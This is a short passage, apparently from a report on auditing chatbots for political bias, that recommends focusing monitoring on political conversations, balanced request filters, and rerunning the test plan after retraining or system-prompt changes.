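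Monitoring should concentrate on political conversations. If fewer than 0.01% of all responses show signs of bias, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a random sample of 100,000 would contain fewer than ten such responses, too few to reveal a change. A filter for political requests would find more, but it needs to recognise requests from each side equally well. The developer should also rerun the full test plan after each new round of training or change of system prompt, and add topics as new disputes arise.
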